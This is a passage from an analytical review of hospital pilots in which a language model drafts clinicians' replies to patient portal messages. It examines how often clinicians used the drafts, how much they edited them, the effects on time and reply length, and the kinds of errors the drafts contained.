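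Those two hospitals would differ greatly in whether the draft settles the decision. A clinician who starts from the draft once in a while has probably looked at it and liked it. One who starts nearly every reply that way may click the button out of habit, which makes the draft much closer to a default for her, even though she has to choose between two buttons. An average of 20% can hide a small group of such clinicians, and their patients would be most exposed to errors in the drafts.

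### Whether better prompts raised use

If clinicians passed over drafts because the drafts were poor, better prompts should have raised use. The pilots that tested this got conflicting results.

At NYU Langone, the use rate rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, as the team refined the prompts. But the study had no group that kept the old prompts, so some of the rise may have come from staff getting used to the tool over ten months.

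The Wisconsin team developed its prompt more systematically, but clinicians started from its drafts less often. Its experts wrote an initial prompt, and ChatGPT produced 20 paraphrases. The team kept the five with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about which word comes next, expecting the model to follow those more reliably. It then added a few sample replies, generated five drafts from each of the five prompts, and chose the prompt whose drafts were closest in meaning to reference answers written by experts.

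After the prompt changed at the end of August 2023, physicians gave a thumbs-down to 8.2% of drafts, down from 12.0%. But they also used fewer drafts, 15% (549 of 3,723) compared with 20% (778 of 3,882) under the old prompt. The decrease in use was not significant in a simple comparison of the two periods, but it was significant when Afshar and colleagues adjusted for the number of messages each physician saw.

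They suggest that the physicians had formed their opinions and habits around the drafts before the drafts improved. That would also fit the rise after the nurses arrived, since the nurses had not been disappointed by an earlier version. In *Poetic or Prosaic?* use also declined over the year, although the team refined the prompt several times. A hospital that launches a weak version and plans to improve it later may therefore be taking a risk, because clinicians who tried it early may not try it again.

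### Why clinicians passed over most drafts

Many of the drafts that appear to have been rejected at NYU Langone were for messages that got no reply. The published abstract gives no reasons for the 80%, but a thank-you note needs no answer, and staff may have handled other messages by phone or by booking a visit. This affects Stanford's figures less, because Garcia and colleagues excluded messages that no pilot clinician opened and calculated use only from replies.

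Drafts take time to read even when clinicians don't use them. TechTarget quotes the NYU researchers' estimate that reading an unused draft more than doubles the time spent on a message. One Stanford clinician complained of having to read the draft before starting on the request, without knowing whether the draft was appropriate. Another said it was "faster for me to type". The drafts also varied too much for clinicians to know in advance which were worth reading. A Colorado clinician called some of them "astoundingly helpful" and others no help at all.

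For the simplest messages, a draft may save no time. A Stanford clinician described a refill request that would usually get a one-sentence reply, but the model wrote almost a whole letter. In Stanford's end-of-pilot survey, eight of the 11 comments about length were negative. Tone drew the most comments, 26, and 14 were negative, some because the drafts sounded robotic.

Preferences for length and tone varied by reader. At NYU Langone, physicians tended to use shorter, more neutral drafts, while support staff were more receptive to warmer ones. Staff in general preferred drafts that were informative and easy to read. A single prompt will therefore produce drafts that some staff dislike. Afshar and colleagues could supply only one prompt for the whole system, although their physicians ranged from dermatologists to psychiatrists.

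With harder messages, the problem was more often that the drafts were irrelevant. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, primary care physicians compared drafts with replies written by staff. They rated the drafts as equally good on information and better on communication, but more often found them unhelpful and irrelevant. One explanation the researchers offer is that the vendor or hospital deliberately limits how confidently the model gives medical information, to reduce invented facts and automation bias. If so, the safeguard works partly by making the drafts vague enough for clinicians to ignore, which lowers the risk that they accept bad advice but also removes much of the reason to have a draft.

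### What the click can and cannot show

A click on "start with draft" shows that the clinician preferred starting from the model's text to starting from an empty box. The number of clicks is also a rough upper limit on how many replies contained the model's wording, since clinicians could otherwise use that wording only by copying it from the screen. At Stanford, the limit was about one reply in nine. Across the inbox as a whole, clinicians plainly did not treat the draft as a default the way Penn's physicians treated generic drugs.

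The log does not record how much of a draft clinicians kept when they started a reply from one. A clinician who clicked the button may have kept every word or deleted everything after the greeting. At San Diego, a physician could have clicked it just to get the automatic sign-off. In Wisconsin, physicians left only 2.6% of drafts unchanged or nearly unchanged.

A draft may influence even a reply started from blank, because the clinician can read it before she clicks anything. Suppose the clinician answering the dizzy man reads the model's 40-word draft, finds it too chatty, starts a blank reply and types, "Common with this tablet. Keep taking it and I'll see you at your visit." The log records the draft as unused, but she may have taken from it the judgement that he can wait three weeks, which is the kind of anchoring that matters most here. The NYU researchers acknowledged that they could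 not be certain whether staff read the drafts they did not use. Comparing drafted replies with blank ones at the same hospital therefore does not compare clinicians who saw the model's advice with clinicians who did not.

An overall use rate also mixes routine messages with medical ones. If Stanford's 1,390 drafted replies were mostly about refills and forms, few of them involved a medical decision. The most recent figures, published in 2026, separate messages by type, though they come from a telemedicine service rather than a portal inbox. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* covers 22,157 messages that software suggested and staff could send, change or discard. Staff used 97.8% of the appointment reminders, 79.9% of the reminders about missing measurements, and 20.4% of the messages about abnormal values, where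 someone has to judge what the value means.

The overall rate was 75.9% because nearly two thirds of the suggestions concerned missing measurements. A hospital could change its own overall rate substantially just by changing which messages get drafts. The comparison with portals is loose, since these messages did not answer patients' questions, and staff may have discarded some suggestions about abnormal values because they preferred to phone. Still, staff seem to have exercised their judgement mainly by choosing whether to use a suggestion. When they used one about an abnormal value, they sent it unchanged four times out of five.

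## How much clinicians changed before sending

Physicians answering portal messages almost always edited the draft, whereas the telemedicine staff sent most of the suggestions they used about abnormal values unchanged. Of the 1,327 drafts that physicians in Wisconsin used, 18 went out unchanged. Guo and colleagues describe a near-universal need for edits in the live pilots they reviewed. Still, about half of the drafts that the Wisconsin physicians used reached the patient at least two thirds intact, and in Groningen at least a quarter of all replies clearly reused the draft's text.

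The teams in Wisconsin and Groningen compared the drafts with the replies patients received, because a use rate, such as the 19.4% in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, doesn't measure how much clinicians changed the drafts.

### Three measures of change

Afshar and colleagues in Wisconsin used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. Inserting, deleting or replacing a character counts as one change, as does swapping two neighbouring characters. Turning "keep" into "stop" takes three changes. They rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical texts, so a high score means little editing, despite the name.

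The Groningen team measured the overlap in whole words between draft and reply with two scores, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1. ROUGE-1 is the share of the draft's words that reappear in the reply, so it drops when the clinician deletes the model's words. BLEU-1 is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the draft, so it drops when the clinician adds her own.

Suppose the draft for the dizzy man reads: "Please keep taking the tablet. We will check your blood pressure at your appointment." The clinician sends: "Please stop taking the tablet. We will check your blood pressure tomorrow." The draft has 14 words and the reply has 12. They share ten, counting "your" once because it appears only once in the reply. ROUGE-1 is 10/14, or 0.71. BLEU-1 is 10/12, or 0.83, without the full formula's penalty for short texts. Both scores suggest fairly light editing, but the clinician has reversed the advice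 about the tablet and moved the check from three weeks away to the next day.

She could also have written, "Stay on it for now, and I'll take a reading when you come in." That reply shares no words with the draft, so both scores are 0, even though it gives the man the same plan the model proposed.

### What the 2.6% is a share of

Hu and colleagues summarise the Wisconsin result as only 2.6% of drafts being used with minimal or no edits. That is a share of all 7,605 drafts, including the 6,278 that physicians did not use. Those 202 lightly edited or unedited drafts make up 15% of the 1,327 that physicians did use.

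| Similarity of reply to draft | Old prompt | New prompt | Both | Share of all drafts | Share of used drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4 | 14 | 18 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Nearly identical (0.975 or more) | 110 | 74 | 184 | 2.4% | 13.9% |
| Similar (two thirds or more) | 278 | 224 | 502 | 6.6% | 37.8% |
| Different, but used | 386 | 237 | 623 | 8.2% | 46.9% |
| Not used | 3,104 | 3,174 | 6,278 | 82.6% | – |

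Afshar and colleagues grouped heavily edited drafts together with unused ones. The last two rows separate the two by subtraction, on the assumption that physicians had used every draft that closely resembled the reply.

The table is less reassuring than the 2.6% figure. When these physicians used a draft, the message they sent was at least two thirds the same as it 53% of the time. The share was 50% under the old prompt and 57% under the new one. Although physicians used fewer drafts after the prompt changed, they seem to have rewritten the ones they used a little less. The new prompt may have produced better drafts, or the physicians may have become choosier about which ones to open. All these figures cover only the 27 physicians, not the nurses who joined later.

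The "nearly identical" category can also include replies with serious changes. The 40-word draft for the dizzy man, which tells him to keep taking his tablet and wait for his appointment, is 235 characters long. If the clinician changed only "keep taking it" to "stop taking it", about 1.3% of the characters would differ and the score would be about 0.987, well within the category. Some of the 184 nearly identical replies could therefore contain a corrected medical decision, though it seems more likely that most of them differ from the draft by a name or a sign-off.

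### Groningen's 10% line

Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians at Groningen answered 919 messages with the tool available. They started from the draft in 529 cases (58%) and from a blank reply in the other 390. They averaged only about nine replies each, while Stanford clinicians averaged about 59 replies with an available draft in five weeks, so many of the Groningen clinicians may still have been trying out the tool.

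Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected that some clinicians had clicked the draft button by mistake and then deleted the text. To find those cases, they set a cutoff at a BLEU-1 score of 0.1, below which less than 10% of the words should match. They chose it after looking at the median and spread of the scores, and argue that any overlap below it is essentially chance. Of the 529 replies that began from a draft, 227 (43%) scored at least 0.1, which is 25% of all 919 replies. Misclicks can hardly explain all of the other 302, so many clinicians must have opened the draft on purpose and then rewritten it.

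The 227 replies above the line stayed close to the model's text. Their median ROUGE-1 was 0.86, meaning that a typical reply contained 86% of the draft's words. Clinicians kept about the same share in short (0.85), medium-length (0.87) and long (0.83) replies. For long replies, the median draft had 100 words and the median reply had 91, so clinicians who accepted a long draft did not shorten it much.

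The abstract describes these 227 replies as using "a large part of the suggested text", and a table of results by specialty labels them as using the majority of it. Both descriptions are too strong for a 10% cutoff, although the median of 0.86 shows they fit most of the replies that passed it.

The scores below the line are harder to interpret because they don't fit the paper's own definitions. The 302 replies there had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.58, with about 50 words in the draft and 37 in the reply. If 58% of the draft's words reappeared, that is 29 words, or nearly 80% of a 37-word reply, so BLEU-1 should be near 0.8. The paper reports a median of 0.01. Even a typical blank reply, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.16 and 34 words, should have a BLEU-1 of about 0.2 and fall above the line.

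The software may explain the mismatch. The Groningen team used NLTK, a Python toolkit whose standard BLEU setting also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. A reworded text has few of those and scores close to zero. If the team used that setting, the cutoff separates replies that kept whole phrases from those that broke them up, and the 25% figure for replies that kept a tenth or more of the draft would be too low. The median reply below the cutoff shared 58% of the draft's words, so about 150 of those 302 replies shared at least that much. Adding them to the 227 above the cutoff gives about 41% of all replies, a rough estimate that is probably closer to how often clinicians kept the draft's text.

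The paper's "words adjusted" figures are also easy to misread, because they measure only the change in length between draft and reply, not the share of words that clinicians changed. They are 18% for replies above the line and 51% for those below it. The Groningen team calculated them by dividing the difference in word count between the draft and the reply by the draft's word count. In one of the San Diego examples that Tai-Seale and colleagues published, the draft, about a patient's knee and elbow pain, had 103 words and the physician's reply had 59, so the "words adjusted" would be 43% whatever the 59 words were. A reply in which the clinician replaced every word with another would have a figure of 0%. The paper also gives a figure of 46% for the blank replies, in which nobody adjusted anything.

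### Specialties that opened drafts and specialties that kept them

The specialties at Groningen differed both in how often clinicians opened the draft and in what they did with it afterwards:

| Specialty | Replies | Started from the draft | Of those, above the 10% line | Above the line, as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 77 | 95% | 63% | 60% |
| Orthopaedics | 27 | 100% | 41% | 41% |
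| Ear, nose and throat | 95 | 93% | 43% | 40% |
| Dermatology | 37 | 68% | 48% | 32% |
| Kidney medicine | 68 | 44% | 67% | 29% |
| Gynaecology | 108 | 69% | 27% | 19% |
| Rheumatology and immunology | 240 | 50% | 32% | 16% |
| Gastroenterology | 168 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Oncology | 70 | 21% | 53% | 11% |

The last column comes from the other three. Five more specialties sent 12 replies or fewer each.

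The orthopaedic surgeons never chose a blank reply, and the ear, nose and throat specialists rarely did. They may have opened the draft out of habit, as people do with a default. But in both specialties more than half of the replies fell below the line for keeping the draft's text, so any habit mostly did not extend to sending the model's phrasing. The kidney specialists opened fewer than half of their drafts and kept the text in two thirds of those, which looks more like people picking out the drafts they agreed with. In neurology, clinicians opened nearly every draft and kept the text most of the time. If drafts became the default answer anywhere in Groningen, it was most likely in neurology, although its messages may have been easier to answer. One or two enthusiasts could also produce this pattern in 77 replies, and the published results do not give the number of clinicians in each specialty.

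Some of the editing at Groningen was unavoidable because the prompts ruled out medical advice, so clinicians had to write any medical answers themselves. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues think the rule may have made the drafts less useful, since patients' questions are so often medical. Heavy editing at Groningen is therefore weaker evidence of clinicians' independence from the model than the same editing would be at a hospital whose drafts gave medical advice.

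### Same words, different advice

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues printed one draft, from the norovirus exchange, next to the reply the patient received. The draft suggested waiting three weeks before sending the stool sample, but the clinician advised four. The clinician agreed that the virus lasts three weeks, and also mentioned that the sample was for calprotectin, a protein that rises when the bowel is inflamed.

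In the published English translation, the draft has 38 words and the reply about 80. They share 17 words, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.45 and a BLEU-1 of about 0.21. Most of the shared words are ones like "the", "to", "in" and "that", which two texts on any subject would have in common. The word overlap is well above Groningen's 10% threshold, even though the reply keeps hardly any phrases from the draft. The scores would differ somewhat in Dutch.

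If the clinician had instead kept the draft and changed only "three" to "four", ROUGE-1 would have been 0.97, and the patient would have waited just as long. The difference between the two scores reflects the sympathy, the explanation and the mention of further tests. It does not reflect the length of the wait, which was the only decision in the draft that the clinician changed.

The appearance of "three weeks" in both the draft and the reply doesn't show that the clinician took anything from the model, either. The draft begins "It is correct that", so the patient had probably written the figure first. A draft and a reply that answer the same question will repeat some of the patient's words, which is partly why the overlap in blank replies was 0.16 rather than 0. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues do not state which button the clinician clicked in this case, and the text alone is not enough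 to tell.

They acknowledge that word counts miss synonyms and paraphrases. They considered measures such as BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, but rejected them because they need a lot of computing power and may not capture medical nuance. Such a measure would be better at matching "keep taking the tablet" with a clinician's rewrite, "stay on it for now". It could still score "keep taking" and "stop taking" as similar, because language models often represent sentences on the same subject as similar even when they contradict each other. To find out whether a draft determined the clinician's judgement, someone has to read both texts and compare what they tell the patient about urgency, treatment and the next step. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) moves in this direction by scoring the editing load by theme as well as by wording.

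### Which parts clinicians changed

The few published examples suggest that clinicians tend to keep a draft's pleasantries and edit its substance. In one San Diego reply, the physician left the first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. Hu and colleagues describe the San Diego examples in general the same way. Hospitals hoped for roughly this division of labour, but there are only three examples, and Tai-Seale and colleagues chose them for illustration.

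In 2026, Poursoltan and colleagues examined more systematically how physicians edited AI-generated messages and how long the edits took. According to the summary by Xi (2026), *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, messages that required the physician to deal with a clinical interpretation took the most time each. Edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

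Both can be true. In a hypothetical batch of 100 replies, five might need a new clinical interpretation, at two minutes each, and 40 might need a scheduling change, at 30 seconds each. The physician would spend ten minutes on the interpretations and 20 on the scheduling changes. A hospital that wants to save time would fix the scheduling first, perhaps by giving the model access to the appointment book, but one worried about judgement should care more about the five clinical interpretations.

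The long clinical edits are mildly encouraging because they suggest that physicians stop and think when they disagree with the model's interpretation. But editing time doesn't show when a physician should have disagreed and didn't. Scheduling and clinical edits also overlap. Changing "at your appointment" to "tomorrow morning" for the dizzy man is a scheduling edit, but it is also the most important medical decision in the reply. Some of the frequent scheduling edits may therefore be corrections of urgency, while others will only fix a wrong date or account for a visit the patient had already booked.

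Yan and colleagues asked primary care physicians in their pilot whether they would send, edit or reject each draft. According to the review by Hu and colleagues, physicians rated 74% of the drafts as helpful, and acceptance, which combines "send" and "edit", rose significantly as the team revised the prompt. The review does not report the two separately, although for patient safety there is a big difference between a draft a physician would send unchanged and one she would have to correct first. The rise suggests that physicians respond to the quality of a draft when they have to judge it, whereas in Wisconsin they used the drafts less after the prompt improved. Perhaps people read a draft more carefully when they are rating it than when they are answering a message.

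The Wisconsin study came closest to having the data to test whether physicians edit bad drafts more than good ones. Its physicians gave a thumbs-down to 775 drafts over the two periods, and the team had an edit score for every draft. But Afshar and colleagues report the ratings and edit scores separately, so we don't know whether physicians gave a thumbs-down to any of the 202 drafts they sent almost unchanged.

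## Effects on reading time, reply length and turnaround

Checking a draft takes time, so researchers have also used the audit log to time clinicians' work with and without drafts. In the best-designed comparison, UC San Diego randomly chose which volunteers got drafts first. With drafts, physicians spent longer reading and sent longer replies, but they did not write them measurably faster.

### San Diego's waiting list

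In the summer of 2023, Tai-Seale and colleagues gave drafts to 25 primary care physicians immediately and to another 27 three weeks later. The 70 physicians who had not volunteered worked without drafts throughout. The team compared three three-week periods: before anyone had drafts, when only the first 25 had them, and when all 52 volunteers had them. The physicians sent 10,679 replies across the three periods.

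The log gave a reading time and a writing time for each reply. Reading time ran from the physician's last click on the message to her click on a reply button, and writing time ran from then until she sent the reply. The team measured reply length in characters.

Access to AI drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 41.0) and made replies 17.9% longer (10.1 to 26.2). Writing time fell by 5.9%, but the interval ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise, so there may have been no change. The team designed the study to detect a 20% cut in the time physicians spend answering messages.

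The medians for the three periods, in order, were:

| Median per reply | Drafts from week 1 (25 physicians) | Drafts from week 4 (27 physicians) | No drafts (70 physicians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time, seconds | 26, 31, 31 | 25, 29, 32 | 21, 22, 23 |
| Writing time, seconds | 70, 60, 65 | 71, 64, 71 | 58, 56, 60 |
| Length, characters | 214, 304, 276 | 276, 252, 287 | 210, 211, 212 |

A rise of 21.8% on a reading time of 26 seconds is less than six seconds. The medians are also less clear than the overall estimate, because reading time rose by five seconds among physicians who had drafts and by four seconds among those still on the waiting list. The waiting-list increase may be chance, or those physicians may have paid more attention to their inboxes because they knew the tool was coming.

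The change in length is more convincing. Replies from physicians in the waiting-list group got shorter while they waited for drafts and longer once they had them, while replies from physicians without drafts hardly changed.

Tai-Seale and colleagues counted every reply, whether or not it began from a draft, and did not publish a use rate. The 17.9% increase in length therefore understates the effect on replies that began from a draft. If physicians started one reply in five from a draft and their other replies stayed the same length, the drafted replies must have been roughly twice as long as they would have been otherwise. This is plausible, since the two drafts printed in full in the paper had 498 and 767 characters without spaces, while these physicians' typical reply before the pilot had 214 to 276.

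Some of the extra length may come from the sign-off and the notice about software, which the draft button added along with the model's text. The notice alone has about 80 characters before the physician's name. The paper does not specify whether the team's counts included it, but if they did, it could explain a good part of the growth.

### Faster replies, slower inbox

Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York introduced Epic's tool across the organisation in December 2024. The resulting study, published in JAMA Network Open in 2026, covered 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025, according to *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026). Turnaround, presumably the time from a patient's message to the first reply, was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the tool, but turnaround across all replies was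 8.6% longer after the tool's introduction.

Both figures can be right if clinicians took longer to write replies without the draft than they did before the tool arrived. If one reply in five began from a draft, the other four must have taken about 15% longer than before.

The drafts may have caused some of that delay. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports the researchers' view that reviewing and perhaps correcting each draft adds to clinicians' mental load and may have discouraged them from using the tool. But the wait could also have grown for other reasons. Portal messages were increasing nationally over the same years, and a fuller inbox would lengthen the wait with or without drafts. The study was also retrospective, as Overton (2026) points out in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, and it covered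 a single medical centre.

The 29.5% difference may also not be an effect of the drafts, because clinicians chose which messages to answer from a draft. Suppose a clinic gets 100 messages, half of them easy and answered after six hours, and half hard and answered after ten. Clinicians then use an AI tool's drafts for 20 of the easy messages, and the drafts save no time. Those 20 replies still take six hours, while the other 80 average 8.5 hours, so the drafted replies look 29% faster. If a busy winter then made every wait 8.6% longer, the clinic would have both of Columbia's results even though the drafts had no effect.

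Columbia's clinicians probably chose roughly this way. TechTarget reports that the researchers consider the tool useful mainly for simple messages that need little review, such as refill requests and appointment bookings.

The usual wait for a reply is another reason to doubt that faster writing explains the 29.5% reduction in turnaround. *Characterizing Patient-Clinician Communication in Secure Medical Messages*, a study of 1.76 million clinician responses from before the drafts existed, found a median delay of 0.6 days, or about 14 hours. If waits at Columbia were similar, a 29.5% reduction would be about four hours, which is much longer than it takes to write a portal reply, so the clinicians must have reached those messages sooner. A ready draft may have made a message look quick to finish, or these may have been the messages that clinicians always answer first.

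After-hours work did not fall meaningfully. The overall change was 0.61 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Yesil found that clinicians who used a draft were 3.67 percentage points less likely to reply after hours to questions about test results that arrived during the day, but 4.52 points more likely to reply after hours to messages that arrived outside clinic hours.

One explanation is that having a draft makes it easier to answer from home in the evening. Another is that clinicians who already worked in the evenings used the drafts more. Neither explanation has firm support, because the results changed with the definition of working hours. If drafts do encourage evening replies, clinicians would review more drafts while tired, when they seem most likely to leave the advice unchanged.

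### Small savings at the other hospitals

Guo and colleagues describe the time savings in the live pilots as inconsistent. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues compared the five pilot weeks with five earlier weeks and found no significant change. The average time per reply rose by 11.8 seconds (6.7 reading and 5.1 writing), but the change varied so much among the 138 clinicians (a standard deviation of 104.6 seconds) that the true average could be anywhere from about six seconds saved to 29 seconds lost.

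At Stanford, the ten gastroenterology nurses, who accounted for about a third of all the drafts used, spent 50 seconds less reading each message and 40 seconds more writing. The primary care pharmacists, who had the highest use rate, spent about 50 seconds more reading. These shifts may be due to chance because the groups were so small. If they are real, the nurses' pattern is more worrying for review, since they spent less time on the message before they began to reply.

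In New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports a turnaround 6.76% shorter with drafts, despite slightly more steps in the inbox. According to NYU Stern, the median was 331 seconds with drafts and 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. These times are far too short to include the hours a message usually waits, so they were presumably measured from when someone opened the message. The NYU figure is therefore not comparable with Columbia's 29.5%, although both are called turnaround.

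The NYU saving is also small when averaged over all replies. Staff started about one reply in five from a draft, so saving 24 seconds on each of those averages less than five seconds per reply. If drafts add five or six seconds of reading time to every reply, as they seem to have done in San Diego, they cancel the saving.

At Groningen, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues split the replies by how the clinician began and by whether the reply passed their 10% line for keeping the draft's text:

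| Groningen replies (medians) | Number | Reading, seconds | Writing, seconds | Total, seconds | Words in draft | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started blank | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 49 | 34 |
| Started from draft, below the line | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 50 | 37 |
| Started from draft, above the line | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 53 | 54 |

The abstract reports times of 153 and 157 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.69). Clinicians who kept the draft's text spent 14 fewer seconds writing than those who started from a blank reply, but 19 more seconds reading.

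That comparison leaves out the 302 replies in which clinicians opened the draft and then reworked it, which took the longest. The median for all 529 replies that began from a draft must be between 153 and 171 seconds. Clinicians at Groningen who opened a draft therefore probably took slightly longer overall than those who did not, although they may also have been answering different kinds of message.

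### Whether longer reading means checking

Tai-Seale and colleagues offer two reasons for the longer reading time in San Diego. Physicians had to read the draft as well as the patient's message, and they may have been checking the draft for hallucinations, statements the model had made up. The times are much more consistent with reading the draft than with checking it.

Adults ordinarily read about four words a second, so the 40-word draft for the dizzy man takes ten seconds to read. In the San Diego study, reading time rose by less than six seconds per reply, enough for about 24 words, while the two drafts printed in the paper had 103 and 160 words. The average includes messages that had no draft, which lowers it, but the physicians probably also skimmed or ignored many drafts.

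The 19 extra seconds at Groningen are enough time to read a 53-word draft once, with a few seconds to spare, but not to look up a medication list and think about what it means.

The Groningen results by draft length are harder to reconcile with clinicians checking drafts carefully before opening them. Clinicians spent a median of 56 seconds reading when they kept a short draft of 34 words and 55 seconds when they kept a long one of 100. If they had read each draft to the end before choosing it, the long ones should have taken about 16 seconds more, unless the patients' messages were shorter in those cases. They also spent almost the same time before opening drafts they kept as before opening drafts they reworked. Many seem to have glanced at the draft, opened it and only then decided what to do with it.

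The log counts all time after the click as writing, so it may include some of the checking. Writing time for kept drafts rose from 43 seconds for short replies to 145 seconds for long ones. Reading a draft line by line in the reply window would add to that time, as would retyping half of it.

### Whether longer replies mean the draft stayed in

The evidence on reply length is stronger. When clinicians in Groningen started from a blank reply or reworked the draft, they sent 34 to 37 words, although the model's drafts for those messages were about 50 words long. When they kept the draft's text, they sent 54 words, almost exactly the length of the draft. The two sets of messages were probably similar, since the model answered them at similar length. The extra 17 to 20 words therefore most likely came from the model, and clinicians left them in.

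Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that longer replies may convey more empathy and detail but could also bury the important information. In San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues think the added characters may have been personal touches that patients value. Neither team tested these ideas, and a longer reply is not evidence that the draft determined a medical decision. The San Diego physician who answered the patient losing weight on a prescription drug dropped the model's offer to prescribe the new dose. Her reply was still longer than the draft, at 173 words to 160, because she added her own concerns.

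The times and reply lengths make it likely that clinicians keep much of a draft's wording when they use one, but they are only weak evidence that clinicians check its content closely. Drafts save hardly any time, which is some evidence against the worst case, in which clinicians open a draft and send it straight away. Even for short replies that kept the draft's text, clinicians at Groningen took a median of 43 seconds between opening the draft and sending it.

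### What the clock leaves out

The log records the time between clicks, so it can't show what a clinician paid attention to. Two clinicians can each have the dizzy man's message open for 31 seconds. One reads his message twice and glances at the draft, while the other skims his message and reads the draft closely. The second is much more likely to anchor on the draft's advice to wait, but the log records the same time for both. It also counts an interruption as reading time if the message stays open while a colleague asks a question.

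More seriously, the log can omit time spent on the most careful work. The San Diego, Stanford and Groningen studies all started timing at the clinician's last view of the message. If a clinician reads the message, leaves to look through the patient's chart and then selects the message again, the recorded reading time covers only the final look.

The teams also excluded very long times, which they had good reason to treat as interruptions. Stanford dropped anything over 50 minutes, which affected about 1% of reading times. Groningen set stricter limits of ten minutes for reading and six for writing, and each removed 4% of messages. If a clinician had kept the message open during a 12-minute call to ask the man whether he had fainted, Groningen would have excluded that message. Garcia and colleagues warn that the time recorded in health record logs, the time clinicians think they spent and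 the time they actually spent may all differ.

The logs may already contain a better measure, since the health record timestamps many other actions, such as opening a part of the chart. A hospital could count how often clinicians open the medication list or the last visit note before sending a reply that began as a draft, and compare that with similar messages they answered before the tool arrived. San Diego, Stanford and Groningen published no such count.

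## Errors found in the drafts

Clinicians can catch some kinds of error more easily than others in a quick look, so the value of that check depends on which errors the drafts contain. Several teams have asked clinicians to grade drafts, and since 2025 software has graded them too.

### Who graded the drafts

In the autumn of 2023, 16 primary care physicians affiliated with NYU's medical school rated replies to real portal messages without knowing whether GPT-4 or staff had written them. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* covers 344 ratings, 175 of them for GPT-4 drafts. The hospital generated the drafts with Epic's standard prompts and was not showing them to staff at the time.

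The physicians rated the drafts 3.53 out of five for information and the staff replies 3.41, a difference that could easily be chance. For communication, they gave the drafts 3.70 and the staff replies 3.38. They preferred the draft to a blank page in 69% of cases and the staff reply to a blank page in 65%.

These messages were easier to answer than those in a real inbox. The researchers dropped 199 of the 576 messages they reviewed because nobody could judge the reply without outside information, such as a laboratory value or the name of a medicine. A model given only part of the chart is most likely to go wrong on those messages. The physicians also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means that two ratings of the same reply are no more alike than ratings of different replies, their agreement was 0.11 for information and 0.01 for whether a reply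 was usable.

Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, examined 201 drafts in more detail at Ohio State University, 139 for general messages and 62 for clerical ones, such as requests for paperwork, medicines or test results. GPT-3.5, a weaker model than most of the pilots used, wrote the drafts, although the hospital had revised the prompts over four or five rounds. Two primary care physicians judged how well each draft built rapport, gathered information, gave information, arranged next steps and responded to emotion. They found at least one shortcoming in 148 drafts (74%), but on average they would have used at least part of 57% of the general drafts and 45% of the clerical ones.

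### Wrong facts and missing context

The Ohio State reviewers found problems with the information in 89 of the 201 drafts, more than in any other part of the reply. A draft can appear in more than one row of this breakdown:

| Problem with the information | General (56 drafts of 139) | Clerical (33 drafts of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not address what the patient wanted to know | 34 | 24 |
| Wrong about how the clinic works | 21 | 11 |
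| Simply wrong | 11 | 10 |
| Unfounded assumption about the clinical situation | – | 8 |
| Overlooked something the patient and clinician both already knew | – | 5 |
| Unprofessional | 1 | – |

Twenty-one drafts, about one in ten, contained wrong information, and 58 missed the point of the patient's message. For example, when one patient asked about donating a kidney, the draft explained blood donation. These numbers are rough. Lee and colleagues counted a problem if either reviewer saw it, which raises them. But the reviewers had only the patient's message and the draft, so they could not have caught a statement that contradicted the chart.

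The model also had limited access to the chart. For general messages, it received the patient's name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments. It received medication lists and recent test results only for clerical messages. If the software had classified the dizzy man's message as general, the model would have received his appointment but not his medication list.

More access to the chart helps, but it does not prevent wrong advice. In Cao and colleagues' 2026 comparison of radiation oncology messages, the clinicians could open each patient's record while grading. They noticed that all three systems advised one prostate cancer patient to repeat his PSA test (a blood test used to monitor the disease) every six months, which did not suit his situation. Two of the systems had searched the hospital's records before answering. One of these, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, also mentioned a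 medicine that was not in a patient's chart and, in another reply, told a patient to fast before a PSA test. These examples come from the graders' free comments. The study did not count errors systematically, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes were or which system made more of them.

Some corrections fall between an error and a preference. *Editing with AI* (2025) examined how doctors revise model-written answers to patients' questions. The doctors generally called the answers accurate but corrected some time frames. One said, "AI didn't make any blunders. I edited a few timelines," adding that timelines are specific to each doctor. The Groningen clinician who changed three weeks to four for the stool sample may have made the same sort of edit.

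### Misjudged urgency

Urgency is harder to grade than facts because a draft often only implies it. The NYU physicians could add comments when they gave a low rating, and they criticised six drafts as insensitive to clinical urgency. That is about 5% of the 124 draft ratings in the part of the survey that allowed comments. The physicians raised urgency themselves, under "other", so a survey that asked about it directly might have found more complaints. Among the replies they would not have used, they criticised four drafts and one staff reply for too little concern about urgency.

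The Ohio State reviewers found inappropriate or premature next steps in 39 drafts (19%), though they had no separate category for urgency. One draft agreed to a patient's request for a particular blood test when the patient needed more questions and an evaluation first.

Misjudged urgency also seems to be the main reason drafts are dangerous. In the Boston experiment, physicians rated about 7% of GPT-4 drafts as risking severe harm. Lee and colleagues attribute the potential for harm to drafts that misjudged how urgent the situation was or conveyed it poorly.

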